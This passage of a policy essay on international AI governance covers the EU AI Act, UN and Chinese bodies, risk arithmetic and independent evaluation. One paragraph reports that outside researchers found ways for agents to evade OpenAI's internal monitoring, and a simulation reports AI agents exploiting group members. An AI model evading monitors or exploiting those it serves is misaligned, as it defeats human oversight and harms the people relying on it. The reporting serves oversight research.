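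The European Union has the most developed system for regulating AI. Its AI Act sorts uses by risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and places extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, it can influence models trained elsewhere.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI met for the first time in March 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). In July the panel said that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Days later, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva called for an inclusive and collaborative global system (Zhang, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial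 AI governance system*, 2026) but did not create one. New co-chairs are preparing a second Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Britain, the United States and others founded AI safety institutes after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Chesterman notes that priorities shifted quickly. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and many attendees of the 2025 summit thought it resembled a trade show.

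The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). No Chinese developer is among them.

Britain wants to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

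- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards, and the government has offered its expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20's main advantage is that it includes both, but either country could hold up an agreement there.

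According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, China regulates AI at home as a strategic industry, as infrastructure with security duties and as a source of online content. In October 2026 it also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

China has founded a rival centre of AI governance. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders of the Shanghai-based body. At its launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

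Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the Chinese plan with 14 other arrangements shortly before the organisation was founded. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU AI Act scored five and the Chinese plan scored one. They also scored what each document emphasised, adding points for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting points for rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, the UN bodies 0 and the Chinese plan +2. Both sets of scores reflect the researchers' reading of official texts, so they describe stated aims and formal structure, not conduct.

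The organisation and the EU's law illustrate the trade-off between breadth and depth. China's premier announced the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later, a far faster process than the Kyoto Protocol's. Any sovereign state can join, with no test of shared values. The EU's law is much stricter, but EU members had accepted common courts and institutions before they wrote it.

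### Many centres, but few shared rules

International AI governance has many centres, but it is polycentric only if they also adjust to one another, share some rules and can settle disputes.

International AI bodies adjust to one another to some extent. Guey and colleagues interpret the Chinese organisation as a response to Western-led clubs that admit countries based on shared values. Companies adapt products to European law, and governments meet at the United Nations and the G20.

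Shared rules are much weaker, and no binding agreement limits what frontier developers in both the United States and China may build. Similar wording can also hide disagreement. Guey and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which seemed to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant. China's organisation and Britain's Compact both promise safe and beneficial AI, but neither promise is enough to determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

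There is also no general way to settle disputes. Suppose a laboratory in one country released a model that criminals used to shut down hospitals in another. The victims' government could protest, impose sanctions or perhaps sue the laboratory, but none of the international bodies in the table could hear the case and order the laboratory to withdraw the model. West Basin's groundwater users, by contrast, had a court that could bind a city that refused to sign their agreement.

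International AI governance is still fragmented, though parts of it are becoming polycentric. In *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, McGinnis (2016) describes a system with several overlapping centres as fragmented at first. It becomes "proto-polycentric" as the centres adjust to one another and try different institutions, and fully polycentric when an overall order of rules emerges. He warns that coordination is especially difficult at high levels, and that groups that organise early may shape a system to their own advantage.

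McGinnis also argues that in climate policy, the lack of a powerful central authority gives existing bodies more reason to find ways to work together. That may happen with AI too, but competition discourages it. A city that cuts emissions also gets cleaner air, whereas a developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that does not.

Chesterman adds that how institutions are arranged matters less than who holds power. States control markets and infrastructure, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. An international body that cannot influence those decisions would add another centre of governance without making anyone much safer.

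### Which harms need a common rule

As with Elinor Ostrom's fisheries, whether to divide authority over AI depends on how far the harm from one system can spread.

| Harm | Who suffers | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Applicants where employers use it | Separate national or state rules |
| Bad medical advice from a chatbot | Its users | Separate rules, with shared incident reports |
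| Cyberattacks using AI | Victims in many countries, which can also strengthen their own defences | National defences, plus common rules for the most dangerous models |
| A model that helps someone cause a pandemic | Potentially everyone | A common minimum for all capable developers |
| An AI system that escapes human control | Potentially everyone | A common minimum for all capable developers |

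Having several sets of rules is an advantage in dealing with the local harms. If one country's test for biased hiring software works badly, applicants elsewhere keep their protection, and other governments can learn from the mistake. Chesterman thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with many such harms, and that the real global gap is the lack of red lines for AI that nobody could control or contain.

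The global harms are weakest-link problems, meaning that careful developers cannot make up for a careless one. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer of highly capable models has a 1% chance per year of causing a worldwide disaster, independently of the others. With two developers the yearly risk is about 2%, and with ten it is 9.6%.

Whether extra regulators help depends on what each of them can do. Suppose every regulator has a 10% chance of failing to recognise a dangerous model:

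| Who decides | Chance that the dangerous model is released |
|---|---|
| One regulator | 10% |
| Five independent regulators, any one of which can approve it | 41% |
| Five independent regulators, all of which must approve it | 0.001% |

Countries today are closer to the second row. A developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another, and a model released there can still affect the rest of the world. Additional regulators reduce the risk only if each can stop a release, which requires an agreement between countries. Veto points like those that delayed water cuts on the Colorado River would then be useful, because here delay is the safe choice. They would also block more harmless models, so this arrangement is justified only for the gravest risks.

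Such an agreement might not need every country at first. Cihon and colleagues note that the supply of computing power and expertise is highly concentrated, and Scher and colleagues would start with the two countries that do most of the frontier work. A few countries could adopt strict rules and still cover most of the danger, which eases the trade-off between breadth and depth.

But it does not remove the trade-off. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so more countries are likely to matter over time.

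### What if the one authority is wrong?

A single world authority could approve a disastrous model, forbid valuable medical research or fall under the control of one government or company. Its mistakes would apply everywhere at once, whereas a country with its own regulator can correct its own policy. The 10% in the first row of the table is an assumption about honest error, and a captured authority could do much worse.

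Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, offer a mathematical reason to worry about large central bodies. In their model, people form groups to share a fixed cost, and each group's leader makes decisions for the other members. The leader can exploit a member for private gain, but the member may then leave, which raises the leader's share of the cost. In a large group, one departure raises that share only slightly, so the risk of losing a member does less to deter the leader.

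Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the largest group in which this threat still works. In their main example, the group's cost is 1 per round. A leader who exploits a member gains 0.4 per round for five rounds, after which the member leaves for good. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

Allowing for the chance that the game ends early, the leader can expect to gain 0.4 × 4.90 = 1.96. The game is then expected to last another 95.1 rounds with the member gone:

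- In a group of seven, the leader's share of the cost rises from 1/7 to 1/6, an increase of 1/42. The expected loss is 95.1/42 = 2.26, so exploitation does not pay.
- In a group of eight, the share rises from 1/8 to 1/7, an increase of 1/56. The expected loss is 95.1/56 = 1.70, so exploitation pays.

The largest accountable group therefore has seven people. For a group of *m*, the general condition is:

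*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ<sup>L</sup>* / [*d*(1 − *δ<sup>L</sup>*)]

Here *κ* is the group's cost per round, *d* the leader's gain per round, *L* the number of rounds before the member can leave, *δ* the chance that the game continues and *α* the chance that the member notices and leaves. Groups also need at least three people in this example, because each member loses 0.6 per round by giving up control and only a group of three or more saves that much. For all 30 people to belong to accountable groups, there must be between five and ten groups.

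The researchers then ran ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Five simulations began with all the agents in one group and five with all of them independent. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds. At least two groups of three to seven agents existed side by side in 117 of the 200 periods, but the groups were unstable. They grew to as many as 14 members, then exploited agents left and new groups formed.

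Having several leaders did not protect the members well. After the first period, leaders exploited members 53% of the time in the simulations that began with one group and 42% of the time in the others. Leaders also took almost all the gains from cooperation. Exit was a weaker threat than in the formula because leaders could often replace the members they lost.

This is very weak evidence about states. The agents were copies of one AI model playing a game with invented payoffs, and they had no voters, courts, armies or history. Above all, they were equals, whereas countries differ in power. A world AI authority might lose little if Laos left, but it could collapse without the United States or China, so its officials would have a strong reason to please those two. The number seven is also no guide to how many countries should share an authority. The useful, narrower lesson is that a right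 to leave restrains a central body only if a departure would hurt it.

### One standard, several checkers

Governments could reduce the risk of error by separating setting standards from checking compliance. One international minimum standard could apply to every developer of highly capable models, while several independent evaluators test whether developers meet it.

Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a laboratory has missed. In 2026, two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had also left some training runs unmonitored. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models, according to its own *How we detect frontier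 model misalignment* (2026).

This is an example of adaptation after an outside check, though nobody has measured how much harm it prevented. It may also be an unusually favourable example, because OpenAI gave the researchers deep access. When a developer refuses access, there is no comparable record of what outsiders would have found.

Evaluators add little if they share blind spots, as fishery regulators do when they rely on the same faulty survey. If a laboratory and an evaluator each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% of the time when a shared cause gives them the same result in half of all cases. Shared causes are plausible because laboratories use similar training methods, and evaluators may use the laboratories' own models to help with tests. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite research in which different language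 models gave similar answers to open-ended prompts, and warn that formally separate centres may therefore behave alike.

The same similarity slightly weakens the weakest-link argument for a single authority. If, half of the time, a shared cause decided the outcome for all ten developers in the earlier example, the yearly chance that at least one caused a disaster would fall from 9.6% to 5.3%. But several developers might then fail together, and a disaster with several sources would be harder to contain.

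Evaluators would therefore need different methods, different funders and, ideally, backing from different governments. Britain's institute and the auditors hired under the White House accord could provide some of this variety. Evaluators would also need the power to act on their findings. The four guardrails of the Manchester Compact would let independent experts check developers, but they do not mention any power to stop a release.
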